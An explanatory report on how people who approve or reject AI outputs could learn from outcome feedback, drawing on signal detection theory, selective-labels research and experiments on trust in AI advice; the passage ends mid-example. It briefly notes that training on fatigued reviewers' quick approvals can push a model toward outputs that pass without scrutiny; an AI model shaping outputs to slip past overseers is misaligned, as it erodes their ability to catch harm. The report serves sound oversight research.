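# Outcome feedback for people who review AI outputs

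## What is an outcome feedback loop for people who review AI outputs?

Outcome feedback is information a person receives about what happened after a decision, or what would have happened had they decided otherwise. An outcome feedback loop is a process for delivering this information and then checking whether later decisions change. Weather forecasters get one automatically because they see the next day whether it rained. People who review AI outputs rarely get one. They approve or reject an output, move on to the next, and seldom learn what happened afterward.

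In this report, a reviewer is a person who approves or rejects an AI output or proposed action before it takes effect, or who rates it for training. Someone using an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps by operating other software) gets a permission prompt before the agent deletes files or spends money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve so many of these prompts that they stop paying close attention, a condition known as approval fatigue. Code reviewers decide whether a program written by a coding agent may go into the product, and Mitchell and colleagues report that some experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its automatic tests. A content moderator confirms or overturns a classifier's proposal to take down a post. In a hospital, an AI tool marks a suspected bleed on a head scan, and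 a radiologist accepts the finding or overrides it. A training rater compares two chatbot answers and marks the better one, and the developer uses many such marks to adjust the model. Unlike the other reviewers' decisions, a rater's mark has no direct effect outside training and matters only later, when it has been combined with other raters' marks to change the model.

### The steps of the loop

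Suppose an AI agent that cleans up a company's database proposes to delete 4,000 customer records as duplicates, and a reviewer approves. Three weeks later, an accountant finds that the invoices attached to some of those records are missing. Several things have to happen before the reviewer can learn from this.

1. The company records the decision when the reviewer makes it, together with the evidence on the screen at that moment. If the log holds only the word "approved", nobody can tell afterwards whether the reviewer could have seen the invoices.
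2. Somebody detects the harm and reports it. The accountant might not have looked until the annual audit, or might have blamed a colleague and kept quiet.
3. An investigator links the harm to the decision, tracing the missing invoices back to the deletion and the deletion back to the approval.
4. Someone judges the link. Perhaps a backup should have saved the invoices and failed, so that the approval was one cause among several. Establishing how far a particular decision contributed is called attribution, and it can be the most contested part of the whole business.
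5. The company informs the reviewer, in a form that lets them connect the news with what they saw at the time.
6. Someone checks whether the reviewer's later decisions change, and whether they change for the better. A company that skips this has sent a message and doesn't know whether it has a loop.

Failures compound across the steps. If each of the first five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, reviewers would hear about roughly a third of the harms they had let through (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

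Researchers who study human oversight of AI have also begun to describe it as a loop, though usually a different one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models oversight as a control loop, like the one a thermostat uses to hold a room at a set temperature. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the effects of the intervention show up in the next round of monitoring. Oversight counts as effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. The loop mainly carries information about the AI system and its task. Information about the overseer's own past decisions has a small role. The paper lists "feedback on past outcomes", along with training and clear standards, among the things that help people interpret warning signs.

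That framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. In the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that organisations can achieve effective oversight only iteratively, and they include long-term performance outcomes among the measures to use. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), focuses more on the individual reviewer. They asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests and then sketch the interface they would have wanted. One of the twelve resulting design considerations is feedback on the effect of interventions, such as the number of students who passed because a reviewer stepped in. Faas and colleagues add that the outcomes of some tasks become known only over time, and that too much feedback can overload people. None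 of these three works measured whether reviewers make better decisions after learning about outcomes.

### Feedback to the reviewer and feedback to the model

In AI development, "human feedback" usually means information that goes from people to the model. Developers train the model on reviewers' corrections or use them to rewrite its instructions. Outcome feedback is information for reviewers about what became of their decisions, and a company can provide either kind without the other.

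The first of these situations arose in a field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), which followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read anonymised chats between students and an AI learning assistant, which had 159 users, and commented on at least five conversations a week. The chats had already taken place, so the tutors could not block anything. After six weeks, seven of the eight said it was unclear whether their comments had any effect. In week nine the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions based on those comments, but at the end of term all eight tutors raised the same concern. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design cannot make up for the missing connection between a reviewer's interventions, the system's behaviour and the people it affects.

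This study provides scarce direct evidence about reviewers of AI outputs, but only about how the work feels. It did not measure whether the tutors became better or worse at spotting bad answers. The feedback they missed most was news of their influence on the assistant, which is a bit different from learning that a chat they had thought harmless had misled a student.

The two flows are connected. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat a tired reviewer's quick approvals as signs of success, training can push the model towards outputs that are easy to approve without much scrutiny. The quality of the reviewer's judgement therefore affects both the output at hand and the models that learn from the verdict.

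### Outcome feedback and process feedback

Outcome feedback concerns what followed a reviewer's decision, or would have followed. Process feedback concerns how well the reviewer decided on the evidence then available. In the database case the outcome was bad, but if the approval screen listed the records and gave no hint of the invoices, a fair judge of the process might fault the screen rather than the approval. A reviewer can also approve a deletion without reading it and still get a good outcome because the records really are duplicates.

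The tutors in the statistics course received some process feedback. The features the researchers added included an inbox with comments on the tutors' own comments, which one tutor valued but wanted more often and in real time. Mitchell and colleagues list checks on reviewers, including audits, in which someone re-examines past decisions, and planted errors, which are known mistakes slipped into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. The organisation can tell for certain whether a reviewer missed a planted error, but it can't learn the consequences of a real miss this way because it made the error up.

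### The four results of a decision

An output is either harmful or harmless, and the reviewer either approves or rejects it, which makes four possible results. An approved harmful output is a miss, and a rejected harmful output is a catch. A rejected harmless output is a false alarm. An approved harmless output is a correct approval, which is by far the most common result in most jobs.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month, 200 of which would do harm if released. The company's reviewers reject 140 of the 200 harmful outputs and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones.

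| | Harmful if released (200) | Harmless (9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (9,370) | 60 misses | 9,310 correct approvals |
| Rejected (630) | 140 catches | 490 false alarms |

Ten reviewers share the work equally. In a month, each approves 937 outputs, including six misses, and rejects 63, of which 14 are catches and 49 are false alarms. More than three-quarters of the rejected outputs are harmless, and the reviewers have no obvious way to find that out.

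Selective feedback is feedback that arrives for some decisions and not for others, usually for the approvals. A miss comes to light only if someone notices the damage and complains, which happens late. Until then, it looks the same as a correct approval, because nobody complains about either. The rejected outputs never took effect, so no outcome separates the 140 catches from the 490 false alarms. Customers occasionally complain that the company blocked a good request, which suggests a false alarm but doesn't prove it, and catches produce no similar evidence.

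In a laboratory, experimenters can tell people whether each decision was right because they already know the answers. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) had people compare faces with identity documents. After every trial, they told some of them whether they had accepted or rejected the ID and whether it was fake or authentic. They point out that no real checkpoint could give this feedback, because if anyone knew whether each document was authentic, there would be no need for a human screener. Much the same is true of most AI outputs.

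### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the company starts sending its reviewers outcome feedback and their misses fall. The reviewers may have learned to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, or they may have become more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures these changes separately. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells the two kinds of output apart, and the criterion is how much suspicion a reviewer needs before rejecting an output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models act as the overseers, applies both measures to decisions to accept or reject, and points out that a single accuracy score cannot show which of them has changed.

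The formulas, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give them, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. Here H is the share of harmful outputs that reviewers reject and F is the share of harmless outputs that they reject. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is zero. For the company, H is 140/200, or 0.70, and F is 490/9,800, or 0.05. Their z-values are 0.52 and −1.64, which makes d′ about 2.17 and c about 0.56. A c of zero would mean no leaning either way. A positive value means that the reviewers lean towards approval.

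Now move one quantity and hold the other still:

| | d′ | c | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers today | 2.17 | 0.56 | 140 | 60 | 490 | 94.5% |
| More suspicion, same sensitivity | 2.17 | 0.20 | 163 | 37 | 980 | 89.8% |
| Better sensitivity, same criterion | 2.50 | 0.56 | 151 | 49 | 344 | 96.1% |

A company that counted only misses would prefer the suspicious reviewers, even though they have learned nothing about what harm looks like. They catch 23 more harmful outputs but raise 490 more false alarms, about 21 for each extra catch. That may still be worthwhile if one miss does more damage than 21 needless rejections. But the company can't tell added suspicion from better judgement without knowing how many of the rejected outputs were harmless. Overall accuracy doesn't help much either, because a reviewer who approved all 10,000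 outputs without reading them would be right 98% of the time.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against this bias may lead people to discount AI outputs too heavily, which would shift their criterion without improving their sensitivity.

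The evidence that feedback can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity comes from other kinds of screening. In the largest experiment by Weatherford and colleagues, with 1,462 people, some of them security staff, feedback had no significant effect on how well participants told impostors from genuine ID holders. It did shift their criterion, and the shift depended on whether fake or genuine IDs were rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a luggage scan. When targets are rare, searchers become more inclined to say there is no target. Feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift in that direction, by nearly one standard deviation, but had no significant effect on sensitivity. The confidence interval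 is wide, and smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so the true effect may well be smaller. The direction is still a concern because only 2% of the company's outputs are harmful, and feedback could make reviewers more inclined to pass them.

A change in sensitivity alone is harder to document. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, first in ten practice rounds with feedback and then in ten test rounds without it. Sensitivity rose between practice and test in every group, and the criterion did not measurably change among participants who worked without AI help. But every group received feedback, so practice alone might have produced the same gain.

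## Does seeing outcomes improve people's judgement of AI outputs?

The limited evidence suggests that seeing outcomes changes how much people rely on an AI system, but that gains in accuracy are smaller and less certain. To show that feedback caused an improvement, researchers must compare people who learn the outcomes with people who do the same task without learning them. Few studies of people working with AI do this, because most experiments give no outcome feedback at all. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who take advice from an AI system, so it is only indirect evidence about people who approve or reject AI outputs.

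### Synergy with and without feedback

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 74 studies. Each study measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people who could see the AI's output. The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

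Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that these experiments had given people little chance to learn. They recorded how each of the 74 studies was set up. The typical study had one session, no practice trials and no outcome feedback, and the median number of decisions was 30. Only ten studies had conditions in which participants learned the right answers during the main task, nearly always after every decision. The tasks in those ten included predicting whether offenders would reoffend, screening baggage X-rays and sorting recyclables. Outcome feedback was also rare in a survey that Berger and colleagues cite, in which six of 124 studies of human–AI decision-making offered it.

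They measured synergy with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average score of people working with the AI, M₂ is the average score of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher, s is the pooled standard deviation of the scores, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. Suppose people alone get 70% right, the AI alone gets 80%, and people with the AI get 78%. If s is 10 points, g is about −0.2. The synergy is negative because the AI scores higher alone than people do with its help, even though that help raises their score by eight points.

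The table gives the estimates, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Given the statistical model and the data, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| | With outcome feedback | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Conditions with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

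(The differences don't equal one column minus the other because the model summarises each quantity separately.)

The top row is weak evidence. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that feedback is associated with higher synergy. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit models with and without a feedback effect, is 2.36, where 1 would favour neither. The bottom row is stronger evidence, with a probability of 97% and a Bayes factor of 21. An AI explanation is an account of how the system reached its output, such as a list of the most important factors. People who got explanations but never saw outcomes clearly did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference (a Bayes factor of 0.59).

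Berger and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that explanations help mainly when people can check, over many cases, whether the AI should be believed. That is plausible, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests that this happens. Explanations made participants rely more on the AI's predictions, but much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change.

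But the figure for explanations plus feedback rests on 24 effect sizes (single measured comparisons, of which one study can supply many), which come from only four studies according to the paper's own list. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. A researcher who decides to give feedback may also pick a different task, recruit different people or use a weaker AI, and any of these could produce the difference. The weaker AI is a particular worry because Vaccaro and colleagues found positive synergy where people were better than the machine. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original meta-analysis's study characteristics added alongside feedback, and the effects kept their direction in all 12 models. This check accounts only for the characteristics somebody recorded, one at a time, and they call the results correlational and ask for experiments.

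They also suggest that the estimates might be too low, because most of the studies report only average performance over the whole session, which mixes a learner's early mistakes with later successes. In three datasets that recorded every trial, participants gradually came to side with a better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals.

When the AI is better than the people reviewing it, they can raise synergy by siding with it more often, without judging its outputs any better. In the example above, people could bring g from −0.2 up to zero by accepting whatever the AI proposed. To get above zero, they would have to recognise some of the cases in which it was wrong, which is a reviewer's job. The estimates with feedback are above zero, but their intervals extend well below it, so the re-analysis doesn't show whether feedback helped people find the AI's errors or only encouraged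 them to defer to it.

### Trust rises more than accuracy

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, varied outcome feedback in two online experiments with 1,511 participants in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They judged 12 couples without help, then went through the same 12 again and could revise each estimate after seeing the AI's. The AI classified about 79% of couples correctly in tests on data it had not trained on, and was more accurate than the participants on average. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned people to six groups, which combined three levels of explanation (none, a general explanation of the model, or an explanation of the particular prediction) with feedback or no feedback. The feedback groups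 saw what each couple had actually done before moving on to the next.

The measure of trust was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate, and 1 means adopting it. A weight above 1 means going past the estimate, which the paper calls overshooting, and a negative weight means moving away from it, or contradicting it.

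Feedback raised trust in both experiments, by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations in the first and 0.10 to 0.44 in the second (95% intervals). Explanations had no robust effect on trust. Feedback had less effect on accuracy. It reduced the error of the final estimates by 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations in the first experiment, but in the second the interval ran from a reduction of 0.17 to an increase of 0.06, so there may have been no gain.

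The experiments don't support the pattern that Berger and colleagues found. People who got both feedback and explanations gained no more accuracy than people who got feedback alone. This isn't a refutation, because ten scored decisions give people little time to learn how to use an explanation, and the experiments measured error on a dating task rather than synergy. Still, a randomised comparison deserves more weight than a contrast between studies that differ in many other ways, so the benefit of pairing explanations with outcomes remains unproven.

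Ahn and colleagues ran exploratory analyses to find out why more trust improved accuracy so little. They found that feedback made people more extreme in both directions. Overshooting rose from 8.5% of decisions to 21.3%, and contradicting the AI rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. The feedback groups made more very accurate final estimates but also more badly wrong ones, and these partly cancelled out. People who followed the AI on one couple and did worse as a result trusted it less on the next couple and made larger errors.

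Overshooting can lower the measured error. Error in the paper was the distance between the estimate and what happened, with a second date counted as 1 and no second date as 0. If the true chance is 70%, someone who answers 70% has an expected error of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while someone who answers 100% has an expected error of 0.30. This measure therefore favours extreme answers, which may be part of why accuracy kept improving until the weight of advice reached about 2. A reviewer who has to approve or reject can't overshoot, because every answer is already all-or-nothing.

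*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants had a series of conversations with an AI assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. In the first, participants received feedback after each conversation, and their reliance on the three kinds of assistant gradually diverged. The second used the same materials and procedure without feedback, and participants did not learn which assistant to believe. Their reliance showed no systematic change from trial to trial, and by the final trials all three kinds of assistant were highly persuasive. Because the comparison is between two separate experiments, it is somewhat weaker evidence for the effect of feedback than random assignment within one experiment would be.

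Reviewers mostly have to spot the occasional bad answer from an assistant that is usually right, which is harder than noticing that an assistant is usually wrong. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) distinguish learning from AI, which improves a person's own judgement, from learning about AI, which helps the person decide how much weight to give its advice. They had 288 people predict house prices with the help of different models. Participants learned more from a transparent model, especially one that used few factors, and their later unaided predictions improved. A black-box model, or a more complex transparent one, made them less prone to discount good advice. Weaker predictors did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity, and stronger ones with the black box. Jiang and colleagues varied the model rather than the feedback, so their experiment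 didn't isolate the effect of seeing outcomes.

For a reviewer, learning about AI would mean getting a better idea of how often the system's outputs do harm. This mostly affects the criterion. Sensitivity improves only if the reviewer also learns what harmful outputs look like. The trust results in these experiments are mainly evidence of learning about AI.

### Why feedback can fail to teach

In psychological research that predates the review of AI outputs, feedback had mixed effects. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations of people who received information about their performance. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases. Sampling error could not account for the negative results. If the effects followed a bell curve with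 that average and a third of them fell below zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the average benefit. Because the effects vary so widely, a company that introduces feedback can't rely on the average and needs to measure its own results.

In a later review, Kluger and DeNisi report that news of failure and news of success did not differ in their average effects, which counts against the idea that feedback harms performance mainly when it is critical. Their definition of feedback covers any information about performance on a task, which is much broader than news of what happened after an output was approved. The meta-analysis is a reason not to assume that outcome feedback helps reviewers, but it does not estimate the effect on them.

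Part of the problem is that outcomes themselves can mislead people. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting in which people learn from the one in which they apply what they have learned. In a kind environment, the cases in the two settings match, apart from random noise. In a wicked environment, they differ systematically, so people learn the wrong lesson from experience. The paper's opening example is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues with his hands, predicted typhoid, and was always right because he was spreading the disease from one patient to the next. He received plenty of consistent feedback, and each new case reinforced his mistake.

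Their main illustration is a personnel manager who hires by test score, and several of the ways it goes wrong have close counterparts in AI review:

- The manager never sees how low scorers would have performed, because they were not hired. Reviewers likewise don't see the results of what they rejected.
- The pool of applicants changes without the manager noticing. When a developer replaces a model, its new version may make different mistakes, and a reviewer who has learned the old ones goes on looking for them.
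- Those who are hired get excellent mentors and do well for that reason. Suppose engineers keep a close watch on risky-looking outputs after approval and repair the damage before customers notice. The reviewer then learns that such outputs are safe.

Seeing more cases may do nothing to correct these errors. Random noise does average out, but this can take a long time. Suppose a company's reviewers should reject an output when its chance of doing harm is above 25%. They think it equally likely that 20% or 30% of outputs with a certain warning sign do harm, and the right policy depends on which rate is true. A reviewer approves one of these outputs and it does harm. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability that the true rate is 30% rises from 50% to 60%, since harm is one and a half times as likely under the higher rate. If the output had been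 harmless, the probability would have fallen to about 47%. Either way, the reviewer should barely change their mind. It would take roughly a hundred such outcomes before the odds typically reached 20 to 1 in favour of the true rate.

By the same arithmetic, a bad outcome is poor evidence of a bad decision. If the rate of harm is 20%, approval is the right policy even though one approval in five ends in harm. A reviewer who becomes stricter after each of those harms is reacting to chance.

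Information about the task can replace much of this experience. If the company tells its reviewers that 118 of last year's 400 outputs with the warning sign did harm, and the count is right, they immediately learn what they might not have worked out in a year. Berger and colleagues, drawing on a 2008 meta-analysis of judgement studies by Karelaia and Hogarth, note that people judge better when they are told which few features matter and how to use them. Well-designed repeated experience can also help. In Hogarth and colleagues' work on simulated experience, participants watched the outcomes of a chance process one after another, then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong. Each simulation was designed to be a kind environment, without the missing or distorted cases that working reviewers face.

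### From taking advice to approving and rejecting

The experiments on AI advice differ from review, mostly in ways that make feedback look more useful. Participants usually learned the right answer to every case within moments, whatever they had decided, whereas reviewers learn outcomes late, if at all, and mainly for the outputs they approved. All 370 effect sizes in the re-analysis come from laboratory or online settings in which people had only one task. Only two involve a system that carries out its own proposal unless a person vetoes it, which is the arrangement closest to a permission prompt.

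People taking advice also face a different question from reviewers. They have a question of their own, such as the price of a house, and the AI offers an answer. In 114 of the 370 effect sizes, people answered first by themselves and could then revise, so they had their own answer to compare with the AI's. A reviewer often has no independent answer. Someone asked to approve a 300-line program, for example, hasn't written their own version first, so they have to find the fault in the program itself.

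The most portable finding is probably that people adjust their reliance when they see outcomes, since it appears across quite different tasks. It is not entirely good news. In the company that produces 10,000 outputs a month, honest feedback would consist almost entirely of approvals that turned out fine. If reviewers respond as Ahn and colleagues' participants did, they will trust the system more and approve more. Suppose their sensitivity stays at 2.17 and their criterion moves from 0.56 to 0.80, further towards approval:

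| | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers today | 140 | 60 | 490 | 94.5% |
| More trust, same sensitivity | 122 | 78 | 291 | 96.3% |

Accuracy rises by almost two percentage points, but 30% more harmful outputs get through. A researcher who scored these reviewers only on accuracy would conclude that feedback had improved their judgement.

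## What do reviewers learn if they see only the results of what they approved?

Reviewers learn how often their approvals go wrong but almost nothing about their rejections, because a rejected output never takes effect. Experiments on similar tasks suggest that people guess how their rejections would have turned out, and often assume they were right to reject. This evidence is indirect, because the participants judged companies, job applicants and investments rather than AI outputs.

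When a decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome, or label, machine-learning researchers call it the selective labels problem. In the usual example, a judge who releases a defendant on bail can later find out whether he committed another crime before trial, but if the judge detains him, nobody finds out what he would have done. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2017 and connects it to verification bias, which medical researchers have studied since at least 1983. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients they suspect of having a disease, so a study that counts only the tested patients can misjudge how accurate a diagnosis is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that some defendants stay in jail because they can't raise the bail that the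 judge set, so a missing outcome doesn't always result from one person's decision. The outcome of an AI output can likewise be missing because the output passed its reviewer but failed a second check.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) states the rule for a decision-maker who accepts every case whose score reaches a threshold: the outcome becomes known only for accepted cases. To see what this does to a reviewer's knowledge, split the overall rate of harm in two:

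P(harm) = P(harm | approved) × P(approved) + P(harm | rejected) × P(rejected)

In the company that produces 10,000 outputs a month, reviewers approve 93.7% of them and reject 6.3%. Even if customers report every miss, the company learns only that 0.64% of approved outputs did harm (60 of 9,370). It doesn't know the share of rejected outputs that would have done harm. That share could be anywhere from zero to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 6.9%. Another year of approvals would not narrow this range, because it would add no outcomes for rejected outputs. The company lacks outcomes for only 6.3% of outputs, but those outputs include 70% of the harmful ones.

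### How people fill in the missing outcomes

Suppose that by the end of the month the reviewers have heard about only 12 of their 60 misses, since much harm surfaces late or not at all. To estimate how common harm is and how much of it they catch, they have to assume how many of the 630 outputs they rejected would have caused harm.

| Assumption about the 630 rejections | Harmful outputs inferred | Share of all outputs | Share caught |
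|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 642 | 6.4% | 98% |
| 140 harmful (correct) | 152 | 1.5% | 92% |
| None harmful | 12 | 0.1% | 0% |
| *True figures* | *200* | *2.0%* | *70%* |

Reviewers who assume every output they reject is harmful think harm is three times as common as it is and that they miss almost none of it. Both beliefs make their strictness look justified. Even reviewers who judge their rejections correctly overrate themselves, because they don't know about the other 48 misses.

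*Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) found evidence that when people never learn the outcome of a case, they remember it with the outcome they expected. The paper calls this constructivist coding. In the experiment, as described in Ghaffarzadegan's *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, 64 people looked at four figures about each company, such as the size of its staff, and selected the companies they expected to make a profit. Half the companies were profitable. One group of 32 trained on 120 companies and learned the outcome every time. The other 32 trained on 240 but learned the outcome only for companies they selected. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

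The group with full feedback selected 52% of the companies in the test (95% confidence interval 44% to 60%), which is close to the true share of profitable ones. The group with selective feedback selected 33% (26% to 41%). A model in which people count every company they passed over as unprofitable predicted 34%.

Yet Elwin and colleagues report that selective feedback did not impair performance. The two findings are compatible because accuracy changes slowly near the best threshold. If profitable and unprofitable companies are equally common and d′ is 1, someone who selects half of them is right 69% of the time, and someone who selects a third is right 67%. The selective group also had twice as many training trials. The study therefore found no impairment in overall performance after extra practice, and the threshold could still have moved.

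Ghaffarzadegan simulated this with a decision-maker who has a threshold for saying yes and moves it part of the way towards any case that turns out to have been a mistake. With full feedback, wrong acceptances raise the threshold and wrong rejections lower it, so it settles near the best value. With selective feedback, a decision-maker who assumes that all rejections were correct never lowers the threshold, and it rises until no more mistakes come to light. In the example company, full feedback would give the reviewers 490 reasons a month to be more lenient and 60 to be stricter, while selective feedback would remove all 490 reasons to be more lenient.

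The simulation reproduced the 33% selection rate under a wide range of settings, including some where people counted every rejection as correct and others where they accepted that 10% or 15% might have been wrong. People underestimated their wrong rejections in every case, so the data support the claim that they were overconfident about rejections more strongly than the claim that they were completely certain.

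The model also assumes that people learn only from mistakes, which matters because most of the outcomes reviewers see are good. In the experiments on AI advice, people who saw outcomes trusted the system more. Thousands of uneventful approvals might therefore make reviewers more willing to approve, and an occasional miss might make them less willing. None of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger.

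*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) used three experiments to test competing accounts of how people remember cases whose outcomes they never see. It modelled people as judging new cases by their resemblance to remembered ones, and the results favoured constructivist coding, in which people store a missing outcome as whichever they consider most likely. In the company task, passing over a company meant expecting it to lose money, but rejecting an AI output need not mean expecting harm. A reviewer whose policy is to reject anything with more than a 25% chance of doing harm might reject an output they believe is 70% likely to be fine and, if they store the most likely outcome, remember it as a false alarm. A reviewer who did this with every rejection would end up in the third row of the table, believing that review never prevents anything. Constructivist coding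 can therefore lead reviewers to remember rejections either as correct or as false alarms, depending on whether they rejected the outputs because they expected harm or only as a precaution.

### Base rates, goals and prior beliefs

In a later experiment, described in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) set the base rate, the share of cases in which a positive decision would be right, at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Some participants received full feedback, after every decision. Others received selective feedback, only after positive decisions, as when an employer sees how an applicant performs only after hiring them. Full feedback produced the best performance, though the difference was small after 300 trials. At base rates of 0.5 and 0.8, people with selective feedback made systematically fewer positive decisions than people with full feedback.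 At 0.2, they reached about the same rate of positive decisions, but more slowly.

Constructivist coding could explain this pattern, because the assumption that everyone rejected was unsuitable is nearly right when four applicants in five are unsuitable. If a decision-maker with a d′ of 1 sets the threshold that minimizes mistakes, about 17% of their rejections would be wrong when 20% of applicants are suitable, 31% when 50% are, and 39% when 80% are. Stewart and colleagues describe their support for the hypothesis as partial. Based on simulations, they suggest that overconfidence in decisions without feedback may explain the results.

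For a reviewer, the positive decision is approval, which is right for the 98% of outputs that are harmless. That share is higher than in any of these experiments, and the bias appeared toward the high end of the range they covered. In the example company, 78% of rejections are false alarms, far more than in any of the three conditions above, so assuming that all rejections were correct would be a much larger error. But the company's reviewers also approve nearly everything, whereas people in the company-selection task turned down about two-thirds of cases in the test after selective training. To measure the combined effect of these differences, an experiment would need harmful cases to be as rare as they are in AI review.

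What reviewers learn also depends on their goal. *Living and Learning* (2012) reports two recruitment experiments in which participants started with incorrect beliefs about applicants. When their task was to perform well, they hired fewer applicants, and those hires seemed to confirm their beliefs. When their task was to learn, they hired more, saw a more representative group and revised their beliefs. People who hired fewer applicants also came to believe that fewer were suitable, because they assumed those they rejected would have done badly.

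Reviewers might be taught a mistaken rule that outputs written in a hesitant tone are dangerous. If they reject all such outputs, they will never see a result that contradicts the rule. Working reviewers have a performance goal and can't easily adopt a learning goal instead, because approving doubtful outputs out of curiosity could injure customers. The recruiters in the experiments faced no comparable risk when they hired someone unsuitable.

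These differences in design explain much of why some experiments find little damage and others find persistent error. In the company-selection task, there were equal numbers of good and bad cases, the selective group got extra practice, and people learned a relationship from scratch. In the recruitment task, people started with a wrong belief and could avoid the evidence against it. A long run of trials can teach people a relationship they don't know, but more trials do little to correct a wrong belief if it leads people to choices whose results keep seeming to confirm it.

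People also differ in how they treat outcomes they don't see. In three classification experiments published in 2024, many participants behaved as if they were comparing new cases with remembered ones, and most of these participants assumed that the cases they had not accepted would have turned out badly. About as many behaved more like statisticians, allowing for the missing data. People relied more on remembered cases when they were less certain how the task worked. Reviewers whose AI system changes every few months may be similarly uncertain.

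Showing reviewers the missing outcomes might help them learn from their false alarms but distract them from their misses. *Learning from Omission Errors*, a draft paper, asked participants to repeatedly accept or reject products for development, with features that recurred so that they could learn from experience. People who saw results only for accepted products did not learn from their wrong rejections. People who also saw how rejected products would have performed did learn from them, but this tended to crowd out learning from wrong acceptances, which in review are misses. If the same thing happened to reviewers, seeing the outcomes of their 490 false alarms could distract them from learning from their 12 visible misses. Participants in the draft study were trying to make a profit, though, and reviewers who see a miss as a serious failure might be harder to distract.

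### Learning from other people's approvals

New reviewers often start by reading what their colleagues approved and how it turned out. They didn't make the rejections themselves, so they can't recall the cases that are missing. They are likely to fall into selection neglect, treating the cases they can see as if they represented all cases, which usually leads to optimism.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, studied this question in an investment game. Each project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to 22 or more. Participants saw only one of the dice before deciding whether to invest. They also saw the results of past projects, but in the main treatments they saw only the results of projects that earlier participants had invested in.

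An investor who sees an 8 needs at least 14 from the other two dice, which has a 28% chance. Suppose earlier investors saw a different die and invested only when it showed 8 or more. Among the projects they chose, those where the current investor's die showed an 8 would have succeeded 60% of the time. The record is accurate, but it makes the current investor's chance of success look more than twice as high as it is, because the earlier investors had already screened the projects using evidence the current investor can't see.

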